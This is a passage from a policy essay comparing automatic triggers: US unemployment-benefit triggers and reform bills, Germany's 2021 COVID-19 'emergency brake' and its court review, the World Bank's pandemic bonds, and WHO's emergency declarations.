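A different indicator may not have helped. The economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez add job vacancies to the unemployment rate, and their version usually triggers earlier, at 0.3 points. In 2024 Employ America concluded from both this version and the original that unemployment had risen in a way that usually accompanies recessions. Australia's central bank prefers a higher threshold for its own country, 0.75 points. When Australian unemployment jumped unexpectedly in November 2026, Econbrowser calculated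 that the measure was still below that threshold.

The cost of the 2024 false alarm would have depended on the exit rule. Under Sahm's proposal, households would have received one payment but not a second a year later, because unemployment did not reach the required level of about 6%. An exit rule that ends the measure quickly after a mistake lowers the cost of a false alarm (C_F), so drafters can set a more sensitive threshold.

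### Eighteen designs compared with Congress

Congress has passed temporary extensions of unemployment benefits in every recession of the past 40 years, rather than relying on the Extended Benefits (EB) formula alone. A new trigger therefore has to do better than EB and these extensions combined. The 2022 study by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues is the most direct attempt to test whether it would.

The simulation models individual working lives in every state from 1996 to 2019. Each week, a simulated person is employed, on temporary layoff, unemployed for another reason and eligible for benefits, unemployed but ineligible, or not looking for work. The probabilities of moving between these situations reproduce the flows in official statistics. The simulation shows how many people would still be unemployed when their regular benefits ended, and how many would qualify for additional benefits under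 a given trigger.

The researchers then had to choose between a national and a state version of the Sahm rule. State triggers can respond to a local recession, but a single state's unemployment is hard to estimate in real time. They compared the two versions by how each state's unemployment rate changed in the six months after a signal. After national signals, the state's rate rose by at least one percentage point in about half the cases and never fell. After state signals, it often stayed level or fell, especially with the 0.5-point threshold. Some of these false alarms came from errors in the early data. The national version also missed few of the steep rises that the state version caught, so the researchers used it in the rest of the study.

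They combined three choices into 18 designs:

- **Early trigger:** a national Sahm signal adds 0, 26 or 52 weeks of benefits for six months.
- **Tiers based on the state's own unemployment rate:** the one-tier version adds 26 weeks at 6.5%. The three-tier version adds 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. The four-tier version also adds 13 weeks at 5.5%.
- **Ending:** in a "hard landing", people lose their remaining weeks as soon as the state falls below the threshold. In a "soft landing", they keep some or all of them.

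EB currently has a hard landing.

The study applies each design to the years 2001 to 2015, which included two recessions and their long recoveries. It reports how many weeks of long-term unemployment the benefits would have covered and how weak the labour market was when people would have received them, measured by the unemployment rate and the number of vacancies per unemployed person. It does not model how longer benefits might change people's job search.

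Adding the Sahm trigger worsened targeting, whatever the number of tiers and the type of ending. The average extra week of benefits went to people in a healthier labour market than it would have without the early trigger, because the Sahm rule can fire when unemployment is very low and has only started to rise. In MIT News' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber described the choice as getting benefits to people perhaps a month earlier at the risk of paying them when no downturn comes.

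This result is weaker evidence against early triggers than it seems, because they will nearly always score worse on this measure. They are meant to pay benefits just before a collapse, but the measure counts those weeks as badly targeted because jobs are still fairly easy to find. The study shows how much an early start worsens targeting, but it does not estimate what people gain from it, such as steadier spending at the beginning of a recession.

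Congress's extensions covered about as much long-term unemployment as the four-tier design without a Sahm trigger, or the three-tier design with 26 weeks of early benefits. But for the same total cost, Congress paid out when the labour market was weaker on average. These two episodes do not fit economists' usual expectation that legislators act too late for their help to be useful.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues word this finding differently in the abstracts of the working paper and the journal version. In the working paper, they write that the extensions covered about as many weeks as common trigger proposals but concentrated them in weaker labour markets. In the journal version, they write that the extensions "compare favorably ex post". The working paper's wording is closer to what the simulation measured. The journal's could suggest that Congress did better overall, but the targeting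 scores don't measure the uncertainty people lived with while Congress was deciding.

### The cost of automation and the case for it

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that automation would add almost nothing to government spending over time, because Congress has spent about as much as the three- and four-tier designs would have cost. In the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates, however, an automatic programme looks like new spending. The office allows for the chance of a future recession but compares each bill with current law, which does not include the extensions that Congress will probably pass when the recession comes. Gruber told MIT News that this accounting is in some sense why Congress never adopts automatic triggers.

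The American Enterprise Institute (2022), a conservative think tank, reached a less favourable conclusion about cost. It found that one prominent proposal would have greatly expanded both the amount and the duration of benefits in the past two recessions, at considerable expense to taxpayers. The two findings are compatible because the other 2022 study tested only how long benefits last, used designs about as generous as what Congress had provided, and did not include the pandemic. An automatic programme costs little extra only if its thresholds and benefits resemble what Congress would have chosen anyway.

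Chodorow-Reich and colleagues favor automatic triggers, even though Congress has done well on average and the cost would be about the same, because the averages hide serious interruptions. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014, the maximum number of additional weeks fell from 67 to zero. They also argue that automatic triggers are predictable, which would help people plan their job search and spending. And nothing guarantees that a future Congress will act as past ones did.

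Extended benefits were cut in 2014 because of an expiry date, and an unemployment threshold would have kept them going in many states. The emergency programme expired in the last days of 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service, full federal funding of EB and the three-year look-back ended at the same time, so the permanent programme could not take over. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* counts 27 states that offered no extended benefits in 2014 but would have done so under a trigger that ended them only when unemployment fell to 6%. With an exit threshold of 5.5%, the number is 33.

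The same figures show that a low exit threshold can keep a programme running for years. With an exit threshold of 5.5%, 21 states would still have been paying extended benefits in 2015 and 11 in 2016, more than eight years after the recession began. Economists disagree about how to judge unemployment of 5.6% in a state that is still recovering, and therefore about whether this is too long.

The argument that Congress is unreliable conflicts with the argument that automation costs little. Automation adds little spending only if Congress would have acted anyway, but then it also adds few weeks of benefits, and the gain is mostly certainty. If Congress would have failed to act, automation costs more and helps many more people. The case for automation is strongest as insurance against that failure, and its supporters should expect the insurance to cost something.

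### Proposals to rewrite the EB triggers

Researchers had concluded long before the pandemic that the EB triggers did not work. In a report requested by Congress, *Extended Benefit Triggers*, Corson and Rangarajan found that tests based on the total unemployment rate reached substantially more people who had used up their benefits than tests based on the insured unemployment rate. Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, went further. They judged that the triggers fail as a way of extending benefits and thought minor adjustments were unlikely to help. They developed alternative "fix point" triggers and report that these beat every trigger Congress had legislated on how promptly they fire, how many people they reach and how long they stay on.

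That is compatible with the 2022 result, because Wenger and Walters compared triggers with other triggers, while Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared them with what Congress did. EB can be a poor programme even if Congress makes up for its shortcomings.

In July 2025, U.S. Senators Ron Wyden, Michael Bennet and five colleagues introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*. It would replace most of the criteria that caused trouble in 2012 and 2020.

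| | EB today | The 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| TUR tests | Optional for states, at 6.5% and 8%, with a look-back | Apply in every state, from 5.5% in the state or the country, without a look-back |
| Change test | None | National TUR at least 0.5 points above its low of the previous 12 months |
| IUR test | 5% with a look-back, or an optional 6% without one | 5% without a look-back, and people on EB count |
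| Extra weeks | Up to 13, or 20 at 8% | 13 at 5.5%, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5%, 52 at 8.5% |
| After EB ends | All payments stop | People can use their remaining weeks for up to six months |
| Restarting EB | Only after 13 weeks | At any time |
| Who pays | Normally half federal, half state | Federal government |

California would have qualified for 52 weeks in May 2012, when it lost Extended Benefits. In December 2020, Maryland and Florida would have qualified for 26 weeks on their own unemployment rates. Minnesota's rate of 5.0% was too low, but it would have qualified anyway because national unemployment was still well above 5.5%.

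The bill's change to the IUR is narrower than the calculation by Bell and colleagues, which also counted people on PEUC, the temporary pandemic programme. The bill adds people on EB, former federal employees and former members of the armed forces, but not people on temporary programmes. If Congress created another programme like PEUC, the rate would again exclude long-term unemployed people who moved to it.

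The new change test is the Sahm rule with a separate exit rule. It would start 13 weeks of EB in every state, and the government would have to state in each monthly jobs report whether the condition holds. The test would stay on until the three-month average unemployment rate has fallen for two consecutive months, is below 5.5%, and is less than 1.5 points above its level at the start. The average would therefore have to fall below 5.1% if it was 3.6% at the start, and below 5.5% if it was 4.5%.

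This protects people in a long slump, because the comparison no longer moves with the crisis. It would also have prolonged the false alarm of 2024. The Sahm measure fell below 0.5 points that October, but under the bill the extra weeks would have continued until unemployment declined two months in a row. Unemployment was already low enough to meet the other two conditions. The effect might have been small, since few people were running out of benefits, but a drafter could avoid it by letting the extra weeks lapse if unemployment has not risen further after six months.

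The bill's tiers match the four-tier design in the 2022 study exactly, but the study used only each state's own unemployment rate. Under the bill, people in every state would get 52 weeks if the national rate were 8.5%, even in a state with 4% unemployment. The bill also adds the early trigger, though none of the study's results showed that it improves targeting. The bill would therefore probably cost more than Congress's past extensions, and its sponsors cannot rely on the study's finding that automatic triggers add almost no cost.

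A smaller difference between the bill and its summary is in how benefits end. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, people already on EB could continue until they had used up their entitlement. The bill itself stops those payments after six months, so someone with 40 weeks left would lose about 14.

Congress has not acted on the bill since its introduction on 16 July 2025. That day, the U.S. Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, and Representative Don Beyer introduced the U.S. House's version (2025). The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action in the Senate. Earlier attempts also failed to become law. Senator Bennet's office mentions similar legislation from 2020 and 2021 in *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer, Colleagues Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

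In October 2026, Wyden, Bennet and two other senators released a successor that also includes aid for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as building on and expanding the earlier bill. The draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) again has sections on better EB triggers, more weeks when unemployment is high and a softer ending. In *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, Blake (2026) reported that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. Writing before the November elections, Blake thought the draft was unlikely to advance in the Republican-controlled committee. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the new triggers again.

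## Case counts written into law and finance: Germany's 2021 emergency brake and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Back payments can make up for an unemployment trigger that fires late, as they did in the District of Columbia in 2020. But infections can't be undone, so an epidemic trigger has to work quickly. Germany's "emergency brake" of 2021 could put a district under curfew four days after its case count first crossed a threshold. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak, took 107 days to release any money for COVID-19. Both triggers used official counts directly.

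### The brake in one district

Early in the pandemic, Germany's federal and state leaders agreed on restrictions at joint conferences, and each state then implemented them through its own ordinance, not always in the same way. According to a draft law from the federal health ministry, states were supposed to take special measures when the seven-day incidence, the number of new cases per 100,000 people in seven days, reached 50, but these measures had not stopped it from doubling to 100.

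Parliament then passed a rule that applied without the states having to implement it. The Bundestag's *Viertes Gesetz zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage* (2021) added section 28b to the Infection Protection Act from 23 April 2021. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, published every district's incidence. If a district's incidence was above a threshold for three days in a row, the restrictions took effect there two days later. The local authority only had to announce the date.

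| Incidence above | What followed in the district |
|---|---|
| 100 | One household could meet one other person. A curfew ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Restaurants, leisure and cultural venues closed. Most shops could admit customers only by appointment and with a negative test. Schools taught pupils in alternating groups. |
| 150 | Shopping by appointment ended, though customers could still collect orders. |
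| 165 | Classroom teaching stopped. States could exempt final-year classes and special schools. |

An invented district shows how the days were counted. For simplicity, the table leaves out the rule for shops.

| Date in 2021 | Incidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 27 to Thu 29 April | 103, 108, 114 | Three days above 100 |
| Sat 1 May | 119 | Restrictions begin |
| Mon 10 to Wed 12 May | 167, 171, 168 | Three days above 165 |
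| Fri 14 May | 164 | Classrooms close |
| Sat 15 to Thu 20 May | 160, falling to 137 | Five working days below 165 |
| Sat 22 May | 121 | Schools may teach alternating groups again |
| Wed 26 to Mon 31 May | 98, falling to 85 | Five working days below 100 |
| Wed 2 June | 80 | Restrictions end |

German law treats Saturdays as working days but not Sundays or public holidays, which did not interrupt the count. The district's incidence was above 100 for 29 days, and the restrictions lasted 32 days. They began four days after the first reading above the threshold and ended seven days after the first reading below it.

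The brake used the same number, 100, for starting and stopping. To avoid constant switching, it required a longer run of low readings to stop than of high readings to start, and it set no second threshold or minimum period. A reading of 101 on Friday 28 May would have restarted the count and kept the restrictions in force until at least 5 June. According to the Deutscher Landkreistag, the association of German districts, an earlier draft required only three days below the threshold. Under that draft, with the same notice period, the invented district would have reopened on 30 May.

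The law also counted the three days before it took effect, so a district that was already above 100 came under the restrictions on 24 April. Otherwise, the earliest possible date would have been 27 April. The whole section was to expire on 30 June regardless of incidence, or sooner if the Bundestag ended its formal finding of a national epidemic.

### What the case count measured

Parliament chose incidence because it gave the earliest warning of rising infections and an early indication of how many people would soon need hospital care or die. The public could also look the number up every day. These reasons appear in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), its November order reviewing the law.

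But a case count also depends on how many people take a test. Suppose 200 people in a district of 100,000 catch the virus each week. If tests find 40% of them, the incidence is 80 and no curfew applies. If tests find 55%, the incidence is 110 and the district goes under curfew, although the virus is spreading no faster. The brake law also affected how much testing took place, because pupils and teachers could attend class only if they took two tests a week. When classrooms closed at 165, many of those tests would have stopped, and incidence may then have fallen partly because fewer infections were detected.

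Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan describe this as a general problem in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*. Measurement error changes during an epidemic as authorities look harder for cases and new tests arrive, so a threshold can mean something different a few months after it is set.

Case counts also lag behind infections, because an infected person has to take a test, a laboratory may have to confirm the result, and a health office has to report the case. The published incidence is therefore too low while infections are rising and too high while they are falling. The brake's three-day count and its notice period added to this delay. Section 28b refers to the published incidence and has no rule for what happens if the institute later corrects it.

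In a small district of 40,000 people, 41 cases in a week are enough to exceed the threshold of 100 per 100,000, and a single factory outbreak could cause that many. Applying the brake to areas smaller than a district would have spared people who lived far from an outbreak, but the court accepted that this would have been less effective.

Vaccination reduced the number of hospital admissions that a given incidence led to. Suppose five of every 100 people with a confirmed infection go to hospital. An incidence of 100 then leads to five admissions per 100,000 people. If vaccination cuts the share to two in 100, the same incidence leads to two admissions, and it takes an incidence of 250 to produce five. This change had already begun when the brake took effect. Only 6.9% of the population had received two doses, but the oldest people had been given priority, and the number of COVID-19 patients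 over 80 in hospital had been falling for months. However, experts presumed that the Alpha variant caused more severe illness, which would raise the share of infected people who went to hospital.

Parliament had partly prepared for this with a second new section, 28c, which let the federal government exempt immune people by ordinance, with the consent of both chambers. The government did so on 8 May, relaxing the curfew and the limits on private meetings, among other rules. The exemptions changed only whom the restrictions affected, and the threshold stayed at 100.

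Later in 2021, Germany made hospital admissions the main indicator for its ordinary COVID-19 rules. Those rules had previously used incidence thresholds of 35 and 50, as the law professor Wollenschläger explained in an opinion on the bill. Admissions more directly reflect the harm the restrictions are meant to prevent, and they depend less on how many healthy people take a test. But they rise later, because people usually fall seriously ill some time after infection. Under the ordinary rules, officials still had to order each restriction and could act before admissions rose, whereas an automatic trigger like the brake would have taken effect only after they did.

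### What the Constitutional Court decided

Opponents of the brake objected above all that it took effect automatically. People can challenge a government ordinance or an official's order in an administrative court, but under section 28b there was no order to challenge. The complainants included twelve people, among them legislators from different parties, represented through the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation.

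The Federal Constitutional Court declined to suspend the curfew while the case was pending. Its *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law* (2021), published on 5 May, left open whether the curfew was lawful. The court rejected the complaints on 19 November.

On the separation of powers, the court found that parliament had reduced the executive's role but left its core tasks intact. Authorities still interpreted the rules, applied the exemptions and fined people who broke the rules. It also found that parliament had good reason to act, because the states had been applying the joint decisions inconsistently. The court would have been stricter with a law aimed at particular people, but the brake applied to almost everyone in Germany.

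It pointed out that people could ask an administrative court to declare that a restriction did not apply to them, for example because they qualified for an exemption from the curfew. It added that the realistic alternative, an ordinance for a whole region, would hardly have taken more account of individual cases than the statute did.

This is a fair answer about the choice between a statute and an ordinance, but the ruling still came late for the complainants. Only the Constitutional Court can set aside an act of parliament, and its final decision came almost five months after the brake had expired. Kamin counted it as an advantage that opponents can do little to delay a preset adjustment in court, but this looks less attractive when the adjustment is a night-time curfew.

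The Federal Constitutional Court also accepted the trigger. People could foresee when the restrictions would apply, because the institute published the incidence and local authorities had to announce the dates. Both the choice of incidence and the threshold of 100 were within parliament's discretion. But the court judged these choices by what parliament could know in April 2021. It added that the longer a measure based on an uncertain forecast stays in force, the less parliament may rely on that forecast if it could have obtained better evidence. This condition matters for any long-lasting trigger, but it did not affect the brake, which lasted ten weeks. The court also warned that extensive curfews are an option only in situations of extreme danger.

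In a parallel order, *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court recognised that children have a right to school education but let the school rules stand.

None of this establishes how many infections the brake prevented. The court asked only whether parliament's forecast had been reasonable. Incidence fell below 100 in many districts before the end of June, but the brake applied only to districts where incidence was high, and high incidence often falls again anyway. Vaccination was also speeding up, and stricter state rules stayed in force alongside the federal ones. Comparing districts just above 100 with those just below it would be most informative, although those below often had restrictions too.

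### Ebola in 2018–20: over 2,000 deaths and no insurance payout

The World Bank created its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when donors were slow to send money. In 2017 it sold investors $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover with insurers. Australia, Germany and Japan paid much of the cost. If no serious outbreak occurred, investors would collect high interest and get their money back. If an outbreak met the conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, and it would go to the world's poorest countries.

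At the launch, the World Bank (2017) said that payment would depend on the number of deaths, the speed of the spread and whether the disease had crossed a border, all based on data from the World Health Organization (WHO). The prospectus, which set out the full conditions, had 386 pages, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). AIR Worldwide, a private firm in Boston, was the certifying body.

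The first serious test was the Ebola epidemic that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. A $45 million payout required 250 confirmed deaths, at least 20 of them outside the country where the outbreak began, according to a *Nature* article by Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, discussed in ContagionLive's *Contagion Connect Podcast Tackles Pandemic Bonds*. Almost 2,300 people died in Congo, but only a few died in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing.

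Whether this was a miss depends on what the bonds were for. Madhav and colleagues point out that the facility's designers explicitly intended it for epidemics in several countries, so critics should have objected to that choice rather than to the formula. But the 20-death condition was also a poor way to detect spread. Ebola had crossed into Uganda, which contained it. When a country quickly stops an imported outbreak, its deaths stay low and the condition blocks the payment. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, adds that Uganda may have had more deaths than it recorded.

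Congo did get money from the facility through a separate "cash window", which allowed a committee to approve payments for outbreaks that did not meet the conditions of the insurance trigger. The window provided $11.4 million for an earlier Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019.

### COVID-19: when each condition was met

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. All of them had to hold together.

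| Condition | Requirement | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 | Before 24 March 2020 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in developing countries | Before 24 March |
| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths each | Before 24 March |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | 24 March |
| Confirmation | Confirmed cases make up more than 20% of all cases | Certified by 16 April |
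| Growth | Exponential growth of cases in developing countries | Week beginning 31 March, certified on 16 April |

The 12 weeks ran from 31 December 2019, the official start of the event according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*. By 22 March, the WHO had counted 12,784 deaths worldwide, so the conditions for cases, deaths and spread had been met.

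The growth condition took another three weeks to meet. AIR Worldwide compared each week with the one after it and reported three days later. Its first assessment ran until 6 April, and Euromoney reported that case growth in developing countries had not met the condition. The second, for the two weeks from 31 March to 13 April, found enough growth. AIR dated that report 16 April, more than five weeks after the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic.

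On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The last of the money reached them by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

The total came from two classes of investors. Class B covered Ebola and several other diseases as well as coronaviruses, and its investors lost all of their $95 million in bonds and $55 million in insurance contracts called swaps. Class A mainly covered influenza. It had stricter conditions for a coronavirus, including 2,500 deaths instead of 250, as Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* explains. Even when these conditions were met, its investors could lose only 16.67% of their $225 million in bonds and $50 million in swaps, or $45.84 million.

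### What "and" does to a trigger

A trigger that requires all its conditions to be met can fire only once the last one is met, which for COVID-19 was the growth condition. Without it, and if the other conditions had needed no further checking, the bonds could have paid out from 24 March, more than three weeks earlier.

Each added condition also makes a miss more likely. Suppose five conditions each recognise 90% of dangerous outbreaks and each wrongly pass 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

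| Rule | Dangerous outbreaks that fire the trigger | Harmless outbreaks that fire it |
|---|---|---|
| One condition alone | 90% | 20% |
| All five, joined by "and" | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 0.2⁵ = 0.03% |
| Any of the five, joined by "or" | 1 − 0.1⁵ = over 99.9% | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% |

The differences are smaller in practice because real conditions overlap, and an outbreak with many deaths usually has many cases too. Joining conditions with "and" still reduces false alarms but adds misses and delay, while "or" does the reverse.

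Extended Benefits needs to meet only one of its four tests, which kept Georgia's payments going in December 2020. The German brake required several days in a row to meet its test. The case rate had to be above 100 for three days before restrictions began, which delayed the start slightly, and below 100 for five working days before they ended, which delayed the end by longer. A drafter who worries more about stopping too early than about starting too late can put more conditions on the exit than on the entry.

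The rule from the previous section weighs the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a miss, but with the pandemic bonds, investors lost money in a false alarm while patients in poor countries suffered from a miss. Investors could refuse to buy the bonds if payouts looked too likely, whereas the countries paid nothing for their cover and had less to bargain with.

### The critics and the World Bank's reply

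This was Jonas's main criticism. She wrote in *Nature* that attracting investors to the bonds had meant "designing them to reduce the probability of payout" (quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). *Consider inequality*, an article on the pandemic's effects on poorer countries, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions.

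Payouts this rare might be acceptable for catastrophe insurance, but the Bank had promoted the facility as a way to act early. In 2017 its president, Jim Yong Kim, told a meeting of anthropologists that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola.

The delay was costly because an epidemic becomes more expensive to fight as it grows. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. The 12-week wait, the growth test and the analysis together took more than 14 weeks, roughly the time in which the estimated cost of fighting Ebola rose almost a hundredfold.

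Critics also questioned the price. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums. The facility paid out more than that for COVID-19, but one payout does not show that the insurance was worth buying. The Center for Global Development calculated that the cover cost about $36 million a year and protected the Bank against a bill of about $430 million. The Bank's yearly spending had changed by more than that in eight of the previous nine years, so it could have carried the risk itself. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the approach "a dumb idea" in an email quoted by Insurance Journal.

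The World Bank answered that the bonds were one part of a larger system. In Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, Mukesh Chawla, its adviser on pandemic financing, described the facility as filling the gap between the first response to an outbreak and large-scale humanitarian aid. The World Bank also says it chose the triggers in close coordination with the WHO, using historical data on each disease. Measured by cases in the poorest countries, the money arrived early, since those countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total, when COVID-19 met all the conditions.

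The defence of the cash window is convincing, because the window paid out for Ebola when the insurance did not. The 0.62% figure is weaker evidence. Countries with few laboratories report few cases, so the figure partly reflects how little they could test. The trigger had the same weakness, since it relied on reported deaths and on the growth of reported cases in countries that struggled to count either.

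Madhav and colleagues suggest that the growth condition, which critics often treated as mere obstruction, served as evidence that an outbreak was still getting worse and that the money would still be useful when it arrived. They give the example of a trigger set at 20 deaths from the Nipah virus. Forty people fall ill, 19 die within three weeks, and the 20th death comes a week later, triggering a payout when the outbreak is already over. Investors would call that payout a false alarm. Madhav and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the facility's triggers were too complex and too hard to verify, because outsiders could not easily get the data and method needed to repeat the growth calculation.

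A simpler design would release money in stages, with a small payment on early, uncertain evidence and larger ones as deaths and spread confirm the danger. African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme for African governments, has moved in this direction with a policy for Senegal that pays very early, based on laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola and related diseases. Paying early avoids the delay of the World Bank's bonds, but it means using case numbers from the start of an outbreak, when they are least reliable.

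The Center for Global Development notes that a lender like the World Bank can also send money before the trigger is met, as soon as a payout looks inevitable, and use the insurance to reimburse itself. The Bank had committed money for COVID-19 before the bonds paid. It did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured on 15 July 2020. Daniel Clarke, a specialist in disaster finance, argued in Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* that the Bank should have improved the facility instead, but the Bank closed it in April 2021.

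## The pandemic emergency: a trigger decided by an official

The World Bank's pandemic bonds released money only after official counts of cases and deaths had crossed several thresholds. The World Health Organization (WHO) declares emergencies without such numerical thresholds. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on how countries report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders, describe in words what counts as an emergency, and the WHO Director-General decides whether an outbreak fits the description. In 2024 countries added a higher level of emergency, the pandemic emergency, which is also defined in words.

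An official can act on much less evidence than a formula requires. In May 2026 the Director-General declared an Ebola emergency when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases. But a declaration has few binding consequences, and six months later about 5,900 people had died.

### How WHO raises an alarm

The lower level of alarm is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines it as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The amended articles, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), set out the procedure:

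1. The country where an outbreak occurs answers four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours.
2. If the Director-General thinks the event is a PHEIC, he consults the country's government.
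3. If they agree, he can declare the PHEIC and then ask an Emergency Committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must first ask the committee whether the event is a PHEIC.
4. He makes the final decision, and then decides separately whether the PHEIC is also a pandemic emergency.
5. He issues temporary recommendations to governments, which expire after three months unless he renews them.

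A government that objects can therefore delay a declaration but cannot veto it. The committee must include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. That country may present its case but is not allowed to ask the committee to postpone the meeting.

The Director-General also ends the emergency once the event no longer meets the definition, after consulting the affected countries and the committee. An affected country can propose ending it. The second mpox emergency lasted from 14 August 2024 to 5 September 2025, and the committee met five times, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*.

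This exit rule has no lower threshold and no minimum period like the 13 weeks in Extended Benefits. But recommendations expire after three months unless renewed, so somebody has to look at the outbreak again before renewing them. In a long emergency, the recommendations can lapse if the Director-General does nothing, but not because an average falls by a tenth of a point.

### The alarm in January and March 2020

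On 22 January 2020, members of the Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus had "divergent views" on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). The committee advised that day that it was not. By the next day, China had confirmed 557 cases. The committee also complained that it had to choose between a PHEIC and no alert, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level.

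The committee met again on 30 January, as WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) records. This time it agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC.

That was the highest alarm he could raise. On 11 March, almost six weeks later, he called COVID-19 a pandemic and criticised "alarming levels of inaction", in remarks published by PAHO (2020), WHO's regional office for the Americas. The regulations did not define a pandemic, so calling it one had no legal effect. Tedros said it did not change what WHO was doing.

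Think Global Health, an online magazine on health policy, says the 2024 amendments were meant to correct two failures, the missing definition and the slow response of WHO and its members. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) describes the new level as a response to concerns that WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic.

The amendment would have helped more in March 2020 than in January. In March the Director-General had no formal way to tell governments that an existing emergency had become much worse, and the amendment gives him one. In January the experts disagreed about whether to declare an emergency at all, so a higher level of alarm would not have helped them. A lower level might have, but countries considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC.

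### Four criteria and no numbers

A pandemic emergency must be a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, so a chemical accident cannot qualify. It must also meet all four criteria in the table. The right-hand column lists what drafters would have had to specify to make each criterion a numerical threshold.

| Criterion | What a numerical version would need |
|---|---|
| Spread: the disease has spread widely "to and within multiple States", or there is a high risk that it will | A number of countries, and a number of cases in each |
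| Health systems: it exceeds, or is at high risk of exceeding, what health systems in those countries can cope with | A measure such as the share of hospital beds in use |
| Disruption: it causes, or is at high risk of causing, substantial social or economic disruption, including to international travel and trade | A fall in output, flights or trade |
| Response: it requires fast, fair and closer international coordination, involving all of government and society | Nothing obvious, because this describes what governments should do and not how the disease behaves |

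In deciding whether there is a pandemic emergency, the Director-General has to consider the same four criteria every time, which is stricter than asking only whether an outbreak is serious. But the decision is still a judgement, and two careful people with the same evidence could reach different answers.

The words "at high risk of" allow the Director-General to act on a forecast. On 30 January 2020, the epidemic was still overwhelmingly in China, so it would not have met criteria that required the disease to have already spread widely within several countries. Under the present wording, a Director-General who expected the virus to spread could have declared a pandemic emergency that day. A Director-General probably would not have done so, since a week earlier the experts had been unable to agree even on a PHEIC.

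The regulations do not define what probability counts as high. When missing a pandemic would do far more harm than a false alarm, even a 10% chance can justify acting. Few people would call a 10% chance "high", so a Director-General who reads the phrase literally may wait too long.

All four criteria must be met, as with the conditions in the pandemic bonds. This requirement probably causes fewer missed emergencies here than it did for the bonds, because the criteria overlap. A disease that overwhelms hospitals in many countries will almost always disrupt travel and trade and need an international response. Whether all four are met therefore depends mostly on the criteria for spread and health systems.

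### Judgement or a formula

The negotiators had little time to design a formula. More than 100 countries proposed or supported over 300 amendments, and after fifteen months the working group adopted a small fraction of them. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the short timetable, to priorities and to what countries could agree on politically. The final disputes were mostly about money and access to medical products. Countries kept the existing procedure for declaring an emergency and added one more decision to it.

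There are also good reasons to avoid a formula. Influenza can infect millions of people and kill a small share of them, while Ebola spreads more slowly and can kill half of those it infects. A case threshold that suits one would be useless for the other. Counts also depend on testing, which varies even more between countries than between German districts. Governments that report outbreaks also risk travel and trade restrictions. If a published case threshold triggered an international alarm, a government that feared those restrictions could limit testing to keep its count below the threshold.

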